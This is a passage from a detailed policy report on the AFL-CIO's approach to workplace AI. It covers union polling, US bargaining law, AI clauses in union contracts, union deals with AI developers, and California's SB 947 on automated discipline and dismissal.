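Even a careful reviewer might only confirm that the software had counted correctly, and would have no reason to ask whether 100 parcels an hour is a reasonable target. A union could negotiate the target, which is why the federation lists bargaining first. That principle has no effect for this woman until she and her colleagues organise.

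### "Anti-greed" and the "false choice"

Liz Shuler made the federation's case in a speech in Washington on 28 April 2026, saying that workers were "anti-greed" and not anti-technology, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. George Meany took much the same position on automation in 1956. Shuler's phrase lets unions answer the charge that they are modern Luddites and turn the argument towards who profits from AI. Shawn Fain, the president of the auto workers' union, had similarly focused on profits at a press conference twelve days earlier, when he demanded the working class's "fair share" of them.

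The federation sometimes goes further than the slogan. In Resolution 7, the AFL-CIO wants working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, which includes a right to refuse it. It doesn't name any AI system that it thinks nobody should build. Convention delegates did support bans on one technology, electronic shelf labels, according to North Shore's summary. These small screens let a grocer change prices remotely, and the delegates feared higher prices and the loss of shop jobs.

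Shuler's other main argument responds to a frequent warning from AI companies and their allies in government that regulation would let China take the lead. When the AFL-CIO launched its principles, she rejected the "false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights. *AFL-CIO's Shuler*, an earlier People's World article, reported the view that employers would also gain if AI made jobs easier and workers more productive.

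Shuler's argument is strong for most workplace rules. Requiring a warehouse to let people appeal against a dismissal adds some cost, but it hardly affects how fast an American laboratory can train its next model. The argument is weaker for the copyright principle. If American developers had to pay for every book and film they used while foreign rivals took them for nothing, they would have higher costs, and the federation would need to argue that fairness to writers and actors justified the expense. By April 2026 Shuler was also questioning the terms of the competition itself. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes her describing a race to advance AI "at all costs", without protections for people, as "reckless and dangerous".

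She made her strongest claim in the speech of 28 April, calling AI the single biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime". The National Press Club's account makes clear that she meant unregulated AI, a qualification missing from Broadband Breakfast's headline. The difference matters because legislation can remedy a lack of rules without requiring anyone to stop building the technology.

As evidence, she cited a Goldman Sachs forecast from that March that AI could displace about 7 percent of American workers within ten years, Broadband Breakfast reported. That is around 10 million of the roughly 147 million people with a wage or salary job, or about twice the 5 million manufacturing jobs whose loss the federation blames on decades of trade and economic policy. This supports her comparison if the forecast is right, but many of the 10 million would presumably find other work, as some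 of the factory workers did. Their losses would depend on how long that took and how much less they earned.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Shuler began the same speech with injuries at work. She said that American workers suffered 7.5 million injuries in 2024, that 5,070 were killed on the job, and that AI could make matters worse. She then told the story of a worker who died. In Broadband Breakfast's version, the worker felt ill and an AI system told them to continue or risk dismissal. In the National Press Club's version, an algorithm at an Amazon site would not reassign a worker with back pain, and after the death managers told colleagues to work around the body. Neither outlet names the worker or reports independent confirmation, and their accounts differ on what the software did. The story is therefore poor evidence of how often AI endangers workers, but it shows the kind of danger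 the federation has in mind.

The federation usually uses "AI safety" to mean protection from such dangers, together with privacy and job security. When it announced the principles, the AFL-CIO promised to fight for "AI safety policy" in the states and wrote of "worker-centered AI safety". In a later release about a labour summit in California, it applied the term to the state federation's bills on AI at work. In Resolution 8, which is the most exact, the federation opposes AI that monitors workers continuously instead of monitoring hazards, automates safety procedures that need human expertise, or sets an unsafe pace of work. It also says health workers should be able to override an algorithm's clinical decision without fear of punishment.

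The Future of Life Institute and similar groups also use the term "AI safety", but they mean preventing a catastrophe that could kill very large numbers of people. A politician can therefore promise "AI safety" to both unions and these groups while meaning only one of the two. The ambiguity also weakens a statistic the federation often cites, that 80 percent of Americans want strong government rules for AI safety and data security. Some respondents may have been thinking of identity theft, others of their employer's use of AI, and a few of human extinction.

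The federation itself has said almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Neither the eight principles nor Resolutions 7 and 8 mention superintelligence, a pause or systems that escape human control. The closest thing to a warning of catastrophe in the launch announcement came from Lorena Gonzalez, who heads the California Federation of Labor Unions and helps to lead the AFL-CIO's task force of state federations on AI. She said that unregulated AI poses "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Safety campaigners use "existential" for threats to human survival, but Gonzalez went on to talk about deregulation and companies that harm workers without accountability. She may also have meant human survival, but she did not describe how AI might end it.

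In Resolution 7, which contains the convention's strongest language, the federation calls unregulated AI "a clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy, and accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of releasing untested technology. The dangers it lists include price discrimination, surveillance and job loss. It does not mention catastrophe, but this may reflect a lack of agreement among its 65 unions rather than a belief that catastrophe is unlikely. In 2026, the federation signed a letter to Congress, published by the Economic Policy Institute, whose signers eventually included the Future of Life Institute.

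Some of its demands might still reduce catastrophic risks. Financial penalties for developers whose products harm the public would give them a reason to be careful, and whistleblower protection could help engineers as well as nurses. But the federation did not design these rules for a laboratory's most dangerous work. For instance, it asks for tests "before and during use", which a developer might read as excluding a model still in training.

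### What workers told the pollsters

The federation supports its programme with a survey of more than 1,200 workers, conducted with David Binder Research, a firm that has long polled for Democrats. The survey took four months, according to the National Press Club. Shuler announced some of the results in her April speech, and the federation published more on 12 May (Ryan 2026, *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says*).

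| Finding | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| A human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay | 95% |
| Workers should know if AI is monitoring them | 94% |
| Employers should be transparent about AI | 92% |
| Employer has not disclosed how or when AI monitors their work | 70% of those in work |
| Employer has disclosed it | 7% of those in work |

The first finding is unclear because two outlets report it differently. Broadband Breakfast reports that 95 percent wanted a human to make the decisions, while the National Press Club reports that they thought AI should not be used for them at all. Only the first version would let a manager read the software's recommendation before deciding. Neither outlet quotes the poll question. The federation's second principle would let software make the decision as long as a person reviewed it, so if either report is accurate, respondents want more than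 the federation is demanding.

The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* contrasts the 94 percent of workers who want to know about monitoring with the 7 percent whose employers have told them, and calls this a "10-to-1 gap". The ratio is about 13 to 1; ten to one is the ratio of workers whose employers had not disclosed monitoring to those whose employers had. The comparison also exaggerates employers' secrecy, because only about half of the workers said their employer used AI at all, and a company that doesn't monitor its staff with AI has nothing to disclose. It would be better to ask only workers whose employers monitor them with AI, but many would not know that they are monitored.

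The same release mixes the workers' survey with focus groups and with polling by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. This may explain why the federation reports more than 90 percent support for most of its proposals in one place and "above 72%" for some of them in another. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 85 percent of voters in the Data for Progress poll agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, and 79 percent wanted human oversight. Support was very high, but lower than in the survey of workers.

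Polls by organisations with no stake in the programme have found similar views on dismissals. The Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* found that most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring or firing decisions. It also found that 62 percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, though far fewer expected a major impact on themselves.

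Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked 6,594 people in online panels that March about AI in general. Forty-four percent were optimistic about its future and 41 percent pessimistic. This split fits the federation's decision to attack greed rather than the technology, since a union leader who condemned AI altogether would disagree with many of the people she wanted to recruit. Fifty-seven percent thought AI was moving too fast and only 2 percent too slowly, which gives some support to those who want to slow it down, although someone who thinks it is moving too fast doesn't necessarily want a pause. Blue Rose also reported that voters worried about losing jobs to AI but did not regard the threat as immediate, whereas Shuler calls AI "a right now issue".

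The federation puts most emphasis on its findings about trust. More respondents expected unions to protect workers from AI than expected employers or either political party to do so. Among independents, unions beat the Democrats by more than four to one and the Republicans by more than five to one. The question favours unions, since they exist to protect workers. Independents also put employers second, ahead of both parties, which is awkward for a campaign that asks voters to choose between workers and billionaires. The pollsters also tested ways of presenting the issue, and independents responded much more strongly to privacy than to freedom. In her April speech, Shuler told employers that they could not watch workers in the bathroom or take their data without consent.

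### The summit and the convention

On 26 March 2026 the federation and its Tech Institute held a Workers First AI Summit in Washington. Lauren McFerran, the institute's new director, had previously chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces most private-sector bargaining law. The guests included lawmakers, academics, non-profit leaders and company representatives. National AFL-CIO News' *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For All* (2026) reports that Shuler asked the guests to look for "unconventional partnerships" and build a large coalition.

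Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reports that two days earlier, technology executives, members of Congress and Trump administration officials had praised AI at another event in the city, which OpenAI, Google and other companies had paid for. The AFL-CIO's summit produced no new demands, and the federation's account of the day ends with the same eight principles. Speakers could, however, use the summit to address people outside the workplace. NABET-CWA's *CWA President Claude Cummings Jr. Represents CWA at AFL-CIO AI Symposium* records that Cummings, the president of the Communications Workers of America, argued that lenders decide who gets a mortgage using the same flawed AI that employers use to manage workers.

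In June, convention delegates in Minneapolis made the principles part of the federation's official policy. The resolution passed easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The Executive Council, which had submitted it, organised the programme under three headings. "Guardrails" means worker-protection laws in every state. "Guarantees" means bargaining and legislation against job losses, and a stronger safety net for people who lose work. "Growth" means that unions would take part in developing new technology and workers would share in what it earned.

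The resolution goes beyond the 2025 principles in a few places. The federation wants government, employers and "Big Tech" to share responsibility for the safety net, so AI companies would have to help people they had never employed. It doesn't say how, and a tax on developers would work very differently from a fund like the one West Coast dockers won in 1960, which their own employers paid for. The federation also says governments should not let AI decide people's rights or use it as an excuse to cut jobs, whereas in the 2025 principles it mainly asked them to negotiate first. Employers in both the public and private sectors would have to bargain over the development of workplace technology as well as its deployment.

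In other resolutions, delegates called for safeguards for AI in schools, human oversight of automation at the Department of Veterans Affairs and international standards for AI at work. They also set terms for building data centres but did not support a halt to construction. North Shore's summary of everything the convention adopted does not mention superintelligence or a pause in AI development, so the federation itself appears to have taken no position on either. Two of its affiliates, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA, had signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration three months earlier.

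### Elections and public shares in AI companies

The federation wants AI to be a leading issue in the November 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election. Delegates approved plans to mobilise 16 million union voters, according to The School Leader's *AFSA Delegates Help Shape AFL-CIO's Five Year Agenda*. The federation has fewer members than that, so the plan presumably also counts voters from other unions or members' families.

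Union leaders criticise both parties. Shuler said in April that she would hold politicians to account, whether Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, or Donald Trump. At the convention, Chrissy Lynch, the president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called Newsom's recent executive order on AI "not helpful", because it led to more research when unions wanted action. The federation invited no likely presidential candidates to Minneapolis because, according to Axios, it did not want the event to be too political.

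It is less clear how the federation will judge candidates on AI. According to North Shore's summary, delegates made support for collective bargaining a condition of labour endorsements, but the summary lists no such condition for AI. A candidate could therefore praise "worker-centered AI", commit to no particular bill and still win an endorsement.

Some people on the left and the right want leading AI companies to give the federal government shares, with the public receiving part of the returns. If the government held a tenth of a company that paid out $20 billion a year, the public would receive $2 billion, or about $6 for each American. Shuler was unenthusiastic about the proposal. She told Mueller in June 2026 that the federation had taken no position on Trump's similar ideas for other industries, and that public ownership had not "necessarily been our vision". She doubted that Trump would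 carry the plan out or that workers would benefit, and thought the federation's own programme was a more responsible way to spread the gains.

Her preference makes sense for people who have jobs. A dividend would not stop an employer from monitoring them or dismissing them by app, and a government that owned shares would profit when AI companies sold more software, including software that replaces workers. But public shares would pay people with no employer to bargain with. If AI eventually did most of the work, a union contract would protect few people, while a public stake in the companies might be worth far more than $6 a head. Resolution 7 includes a demand that workers share in the economic gains from technology, but the federation has not yet said how people without work would get their share.

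## Union contracts on AI, and union agreements with AI companies

The AFL-CIO's first principle, that employers should negotiate before they adopt AI, is already partly law. The National Labor Relations Act requires a private employer whose workers have a union to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Congress did not define the last phrase, so the courts and the National Labor Relations Board have decided case by case what it covers. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a decision to replace people with machines. The Act does not cover public school teachers and other state and local employees, whose bargaining rights depend on state law.

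### When an employer must bargain

The two leading cases were about maintenance and cleaning. In 1959 a company in Emeryville, California, told the union of its maintenance workers, four days before their contract expired, that an outside firm would take over their jobs and that negotiating a new contract would be "pointless". In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. The outside firm's employees would do the same work in the same plant, and the company was investing no capital. It wanted to save money by reducing staff, benefits and overtime, which unions and employers regularly negotiate. The Court upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

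Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion to keep it narrow. In his view, investing in "labor-saving machinery" is a decision at the "core of entrepreneurial control", and a company need not bargain over it even if people lose their jobs. The remark was not binding, but the Court drew on his opinion in 1981 in a case about a cleaning firm with about 35 workers at a Brooklyn nursing home. The firm was losing money there, so it gave up the job and dismissed the workers with three days' notice, without bargaining with the union they had elected four months earlier.

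In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a firm did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business for economic reasons. The Court held that an employer must bargain over a management decision that substantially affects whether jobs continue only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The firm still had to bargain over the effects of the closure, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to matter. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how it would treat automation.

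The law is therefore fairly clear on software that times, scores or disciplines people. The Court described production quotas and work rules as almost purely a matter between employer and employees, so an employer must bargain before changing them, whether or not the change involves AI.

AI that does the job itself is much harder to classify. An employer would compare it to Stewart's labour-saving machinery. A union could reply that a company that rents an AI system by the month and dismisses its staff is more like the Emeryville company, because it pays an outside firm to get the same work done for less and invests little of its own capital. But the Emeryville company replaced workers with other workers, and the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

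The employer's motive may decide such a case. The Board once required employers to bargain over a major business change if the decision "turns upon labor costs", according to an appeals court opinion published by Justia. In 1991 it adopted a different test for plant relocations, but labour costs still matter because a union can offer wage concessions, while it can do little about, say, the loss of a customer. If a company justifies AI to its shareholders by the salaries it will save, that may help the union's case.

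Many unionists think bargaining over AI's effects comes too late. *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, says such bargaining usually wins a little severance pay and perhaps some training for jobs that may not exist. The writer wants workers to bargain over whether and how an employer adopts AI, since they know how the work gets done. The writer also dismisses fears that machines will destroy humanity as science fiction, so people can demand strong controls on AI at work without sympathising with the safety campaigners.

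Where the duty to bargain applies, the employer must meet the union, give it the information it needs and consider its proposals in good faith, but does not have to accept them. Once the talks deadlock, the union's main recourse is to strike.

### One tool, from proposal to grievance

Suppose a unionised call centre plans to buy software that listens to calls, scores each agent's tone and suggests what to say next. Its managers want to discipline agents whose scores stay low. Employers already use such software, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026).

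If the contract has no clause on AI, the union would demand to bargain and ask how the software calculates a score, whether it marks down people with strong accents, and who can see the recordings. It might accept the scores for coaching but not for discipline. The managers might answer that they don't have to discuss the software, because the contract has a management-rights clause that lets them introduce new methods of work. Most union contracts contain a similar clause.

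Whether that answer succeeds depends on which of two tests applies. The first Trump administration's Board used the "contract coverage" test, which favours employers. It lets an employer act alone if the change falls within the scope of a clause that gives it the right to do so, according to the NLRB's *Board adopts contract coverage standard for determining whether unilateral*. In December 2024, the Board returned to an older test, under which the union must have clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain on that subject (OnLabor, 2024). A general clause about new methods would probably cover the call-centre software under "contract coverage", but probably not under the older test.

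The union can't rely on the older test, however. Several federal appeals courts have rejected it, including the one in Washington, where an employer could appeal any Board ruling it lost. The Board's positions also change as presidents replace its members. According to the Center for American Progress, a 2022 memo by the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, argued that many AI tools employers used were already illegal under settled law and urged the Board to protect workers from intrusive algorithmic management. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

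A union is safer with its own clause on AI. The call-centre union might win sixty days' notice of any new system, a ban on disciplining anyone based on a score alone, and the right to see and correct the data. If a manager disciplines an agent over a low score, the agent files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. A union steward and the managers try to settle it in one or more meetings. If they fail, the union can usually take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge acceptable to both sides whose decision is binding.

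The arbitrator's main job is to decide whether the company followed the contract, regardless of his or her opinion of the software. If the clause requires the manager to listen to the calls, the union can show that nobody did. If it requires only "meaningful human review", the two sides will argue about what that means after someone has already received a warning.

Journalists at Politico won an arbitration over their contract, which required sixty days' notice of AI that would substantially affect their work and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events, and it later offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. The union filed a grievance, and in November 2025 the arbitrator found that management had broken the contract, as Allwork.Space also reports. Politico then dismantled the tools, according to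 Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

The clause gave the union notice and a chance to bargain but no veto, so Axios overstates the union's power when it writes that management introduced the tools without the union's permission. Axios also describes the tools as inaccurate. The ruling took more than a year, and a newsroom could replace one AI product with another in that time. The dispute is still the clearest case of an American union using an AI clause to get a working product withdrawn.

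Workers who have just voted for a union but have no contract yet are in a weaker position. In February 2026 the Board decided, by two votes to one, not to make employers who refuse to bargain compensate workers for the pay and benefits they might have won. According to Franczek's *NLRB declines to expand remedies in refusal to bargain cases*, the majority reasoned that the Board may not impose contract terms and that refusing to bargain is an employer's only way to get a court to review the union's election. Delay therefore costs employers little, but it carries one risk. JD Supra's *NLRB Declines to Overrule Ex‑Cell‑O* warns that a company that changes working conditions while it contests the union may have to reverse the changes if it loses. These changes could include new monitoring software.

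### What the main agreements ban and allow

| Agreement | Banned | Allowed on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America and the studios, 2023 | Treating AI as a writer; making a writer use AI | A writer may use AI if the company consents; the company must disclose AI material it gives to a writer |
| SAG-AFTRA and the studios, 2023 | Using an actor's digital replica without consent, with exceptions for uses such as satire | Replicas, with consent and pay; wholly artificial performers, after notice and bargaining |
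| SAG-AFTRA and video-game companies, 2025 | Generating new material from a replica after the actor suspends consent during a strike | Replicas, with consent, disclosure and pay |
| Communications Workers of America and ZeniMax, 2025 | No named use, though AI should support workers and not replace them | New AI tools, after notice and negotiation |
| East Coast dockers and port employers, 2024–30 | Fully automated terminals and equipment | Semi-automated equipment, once the two sides agree on staffing |
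| National Nurses United and some hospitals | Nothing outright | Software that calculates nursing needs, with negotiation over its use |

The writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won an agreement whose value lies in its definition of "literary material", which excludes anything AI produces. Without that rule, a studio could have had software produce a poor first draft, then hired a writer to fix it for the lower fee that a rewrite earns and with a smaller claim to the credit. The agreement instead treats that writer as the first writer. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* summarises the deal as requiring studios to disclose AI use to the public, but it only requires them to tell the writer.

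The writers reserved the right to argue later that using their scripts to train AI was unlawful, but they did not get a ban on it. In December 2024 the guild urged the studios to sue AI companies that had trained on its members' work, because it could not file a grievance against developers that had not signed its contract.

SAG-AFTRA, whose 2023 strike lasted 118 days, focused on actors' consent to digital replicas. A studio that scans an actor must describe how it intends to use the replica, and when the replica appears in a scene, the studio must pay the actor for the days the scene would have taken in person. Stars can refuse, but an unknown actor who does so may lose the part. The AFL-CIO's demand for workers' consent to monitoring has the same weakness. The union's rights are weakest over AI-generated performers that resemble no one in particular. The studio must tell the union and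 bargain over them, but no individual can withhold consent, because the software has copied no identifiable person.

The writers' agreement with the studios expired on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June, so both unions had to bargain over AI again within three years.

Video-game actors struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and won the right to suspend their consent to AI use during a strike, which film actors had not won in 2023. If a company could keep generating a striking actor's voice, it would have little reason to settle with her. New York's printers faced the same problem in 1974, when the Daily News published without them.

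During that strike SAG-AFTRA also tested whether an individual's consent is enough to permit an AI copy of a voice. Epic Games had used AI to give Darth Vader the voice of the late James Earl Jones in Fortnite, with his family's agreement. In May 2025 the union filed a charge with the Labor Board, alleging that Epic's subsidiary had replaced the work of human performers without notice or bargaining. The family could license the voice, but other actors had been earning money by imitating it, and the union claimed a right to negotiate on those actors' behalf.

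ZeniMax is unusual because its owner, Microsoft, also develops and sells AI, so its workers bargain with a company that is both developer and deployer. Their contract covers only their own workplace and gives them no say over the tools Microsoft sells to other employers.

The dockers' ban is the most sweeping in the table, although Mills Rodrigo lists their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, among those that have stayed relatively quiet on AI. West Coast dockers sold employers the right to mechanise in 1960, but this East Coast union has refused to accept full automation at any price until at least September 2030. It also polices its contract. In June 2024 it broke off talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was admitting trucks through an automatic gate without its members. The dockers can enforce such terms because they have a power few other workers have.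 Their strikes can stop cargo at every large port from Maine to Texas, as one did for three days in October 2024.

Nurses have gained less. In Hsu's account, even the hospitals that negotiated over their staffing software kept it. The nurses' legal case looks strong, since the number of patients a nurse must care for is plainly a condition of employment. But a hospital that has built its schedules around the software can keep using it during months of good-faith bargaining.

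### How many workers have a clause on AI

Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told Axios that his union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Other unions are trying to catch up. In talks in spring 2026, they prioritized language against mass layoffs and excessive surveillance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026).

The best collection of clauses is at the University of California, Berkeley. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) draws on a review of more than 500 contracts and reproduces provisions on technology from over 175 of them. Some of these provisions are long-standing and do not mention AI. In Technically's *Automation meets arbitration*, Kresge describes a shift from general language about "technology" to rules for particular tools, including generative AI. Unions ask for notice, information about how a system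 works and a formal role in discussing it. Other clauses apply once the system is in use and cover retraining, job protection or limits on surveillance. The collection shows what unions can win, but it isn't a random sample, so it can't show how common such clauses are.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed union members about automated management and monitoring in a study for Equitable Growth, a research centre in Washington. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,634 members for him in January and February 2025.

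| Members' answers about their contract | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one provision on automated management or monitoring | 38% |
| Employer must notify workers before introducing such tools | 23% |
| Employer must explain how it will use the data | 18% |
| Workers may correct the data | 12% |
| Don't know | 42% |

Most members who reported any protection reported only one or two provisions. These are members' beliefs about contracts that many of them have never read, and Hertel-Fernandez did not check them against the texts. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a provision, at 51 percent, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. If unions had only recently started to bargain over AI, members with newer contracts should have been more likely to report one. This suggests that some members were guessing, or were thinking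 of older rules on cameras and time clocks.

Provisions were about 7 percentage points more common where the union had prepared to strike, and also where it had invited members into the bargaining sessions. These are correlations, but they held in comparisons of members of the same union and sector. Workers in transport, warehousing and retail reported a lot of monitoring. Across nine industries, the share of members with contract protection was, if anything, lower where monitoring was more common.

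A clause also does not guarantee influence. Of all members surveyed, 38 percent agreed that they had meaningful input into the technology at their job and 34 percent disagreed. About a quarter understood how the tools affected them but felt they had no say. Members who reported a clause were more likely to feel they had a say, although a union strong enough to win the clause may have given them that influence anyway.

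Only a tenth of American employees belong to a union, so the 38 percent of members with such a provision make up about 4 percent of all employees. Even if every member who answered "don't know" had one, the share would be only 8 percent. Axios counts about 130 million workers without union representation. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that Congress could easily turn the rules unions have negotiated into federal policy if it had the will.

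Two think tanks close to the unions would change bargaining law instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026 in a series with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, recommends passing the PRO Act, a bill that unions have supported for years. Among other things, the bill would send a new union and employer to binding arbitration if they could not agree on a first contract, so an employer could no longer avoid AI rules by refusing to sign one. It would mainly help people who had already voted for a union.

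The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published two weeks earlier, goes further. Federal labour law now largely prevents states from setting their own rules for private-sector bargaining. The institute wants Congress to lift that barrier for talks over AI that involve many employers at once, as already happens in parts of Europe. An industry-wide agreement could cover companies where no union has ever won a vote. It would also answer employers' common objection that a firm that accepts limits on AI will lose business to a non-union rival. Either reform would need an Act of Congress.

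### Agreements with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

A few unions have dealt directly with AI developers. On 11 December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership under which the company would teach union leaders about AI, draw on workers' views when developing its products, and work with the federation on public policy on skills. Microsoft also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when workers covered by the deal tried to organise with an AFL-CIO affiliate.

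Microsoft's promise of neutrality is the part of the partnership most likely to change people's working lives, because it helps workers form unions that can then bargain for contracts. ZeniMax's workers had organised under a similar promise from Microsoft. The rest of the partnership depends on goodwill, since the federation can tell Microsoft's engineers what nurses or warehouse workers need but cannot file a grievance if the engineers ignore it.

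SAG-AFTRA has used publicity where it had no contract. Mills Rodrigo reports that in October 2025 the union reached a deal with OpenAI to crack down on clips of actors that users of the company's video app, Sora, had made without permission. The construction unions' alliance with OpenAI is about who builds the company's data centres.

The largest of these arrangements by funding is the American Federation of Teachers' National Academy for AI Instruction, announced in July 2025. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million, partly in technical support, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The courses are free for teachers, and the plans include a training centre in New York City. The union hopes to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. The $23 million total comes to less than $60 per teacher, which is enough for workshops and online courses but not for sustained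 training.

*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports pushback from rank-and-file members against union leaders who embrace the technology. One objection to the academy is that a teacher who learns on one company's product will probably keep using it and may recommend it to her school, so the companies gain customers at little cost. Another is that a union that depends on AI companies' money may hesitate to criticise them.

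Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, has replied that the union approached the companies because nobody else was offering teachers the help they needed, and that the union runs the training. She has compared the academy to the training centres that the Carpenters' union built with help from industry. The comparison is only partly apt, because a carpenter trained on one manufacturer's saw can easily use another's, and AI tools, unlike saws, can collect data on children. Her union's record does support her on the second worry, since the AFT signed the Future of Life Institute's declaration eight months after it announced the academy and has since called for a pause.

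The AFT also has a certification standard for AI in schools. Certification gives a union some influence over developers it cannot bargain with, if school districts refuse to buy products that fail. But the AFT would have to apply the standard to companies that fund its academy, and teachers would have good reason to ask who does the testing.

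## State laws on AI at work and the fight over federal preemption

Most American employees have no union contract, so they depend on legislation for protection from AI at work. Federal law largely keeps states out of private-sector bargaining, but it lets them set minimum standards for pay, safety and dismissal that employers must meet whether or not their workers are unionized. Congress has passed no general law on AI at work, so unions have taken many of their demands to state legislatures.

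They nearly lost that option in 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate rejected the plan that summer, and within weeks the AFL-CIO set up its task force of state federations. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, Lorena Gonzalez, the task force's co-chair, compared AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s, after which many factories moved to Mexico. The task force planned to base model bills for other states on proposals from California and Massachusetts.

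Rob Atkinson, president of the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the newspaper that this was a "Luddite-inspired campaign" that would slow wage growth. He thought unions should press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers. His objection applies much more strongly to bills that require a human to do a job a machine could do than to rules on how an employer may discipline people.

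### The "No Robo Bosses" bills in California

California's unions first focused on decisions about individual workers. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", passed both houses in September 2025. It would have required human oversight when employers used software to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss workers, according to Satenberg's *California Legislative Update For Employers*. It would also have required employers to keep a list of their automated systems and tell workers about them in writing. The bill covered job applicants and independent contractors as well as employees.

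Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected that businesses would have to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a decision, since ratings can help an employer reward good staff. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* gives as a further reason that the state's privacy agency had just finalised its own rules on automated decisions, including rights to notice and to opt out. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), thanked Newsom for listening to the bill's opponents.

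The state labour federation returned in February 2026 with a new package of bills. At a news conference near the state Capitol, Gonzalez warned that Newsom would face questions about AI if he ran for president (Los Angeles Times, *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial*, 2026). Liz Shuler and union leaders from Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada joined her.

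McNerney's new bill, SB 947, dropped the general notice requirement and the ban on customer ratings. Its supporters cited a survey from ResumeBuilder, a website for job-seekers, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers, or 12 percent of the total, let it decide alone, but the survey is weak evidence of how often software dismisses people. Business associations replied that the bill still regulated low-risk software at companies of every size, and that any mistake could lead to a costly lawsuit. Cities, counties and school administrators, who are employers themselves, also opposed it.

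Legislators weakened the bill further between the committee hearing in June and the final votes at the end of August.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees, contractors and job applicants | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Main decisions covered | Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, among others | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
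| General notice before use | Yes | No | No |
| What a human must do | Oversee the decision | Investigate it independently | Corroborate it |

Drivers and couriers who work through apps may be closer than any other workers to having a robot boss, because an app assigns their jobs, collects their ratings and can cut them off. App companies call closing a worker's account "deactivation". Uber and Lyft, which treat their drivers as contractors, both registered opposition to SB 947, and the final version does not cover contractors.

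### What SB 947 requires

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to private employers and to state and local government. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that software was the main basis for the decision, with details of a person to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

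The law also bans employers from using these systems to break employment or civil-rights law, to infer an employee's race, disability or other protected status, or to predict that people will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. The committee's analysis describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations where staff might organise. An employer that punished workers because of such a score would break the law, but one that only held extra meetings about unions at the flagged sites might not.

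A manager who signs forty dismissal notices without opening the files would clearly break the law, but a more careful manager could comply fairly easily, because the law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. The reviewer doesn't have to hear the employee's explanation, and the employee has no right of appeal under the law. It also doesn't regulate productivity targets, although a separate California law requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks.

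Some employers will argue that they did not rely on software "primarily", a word the law does not define. A manager could claim that a low score only confirmed her own impression. But the drafters favoured workers on the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

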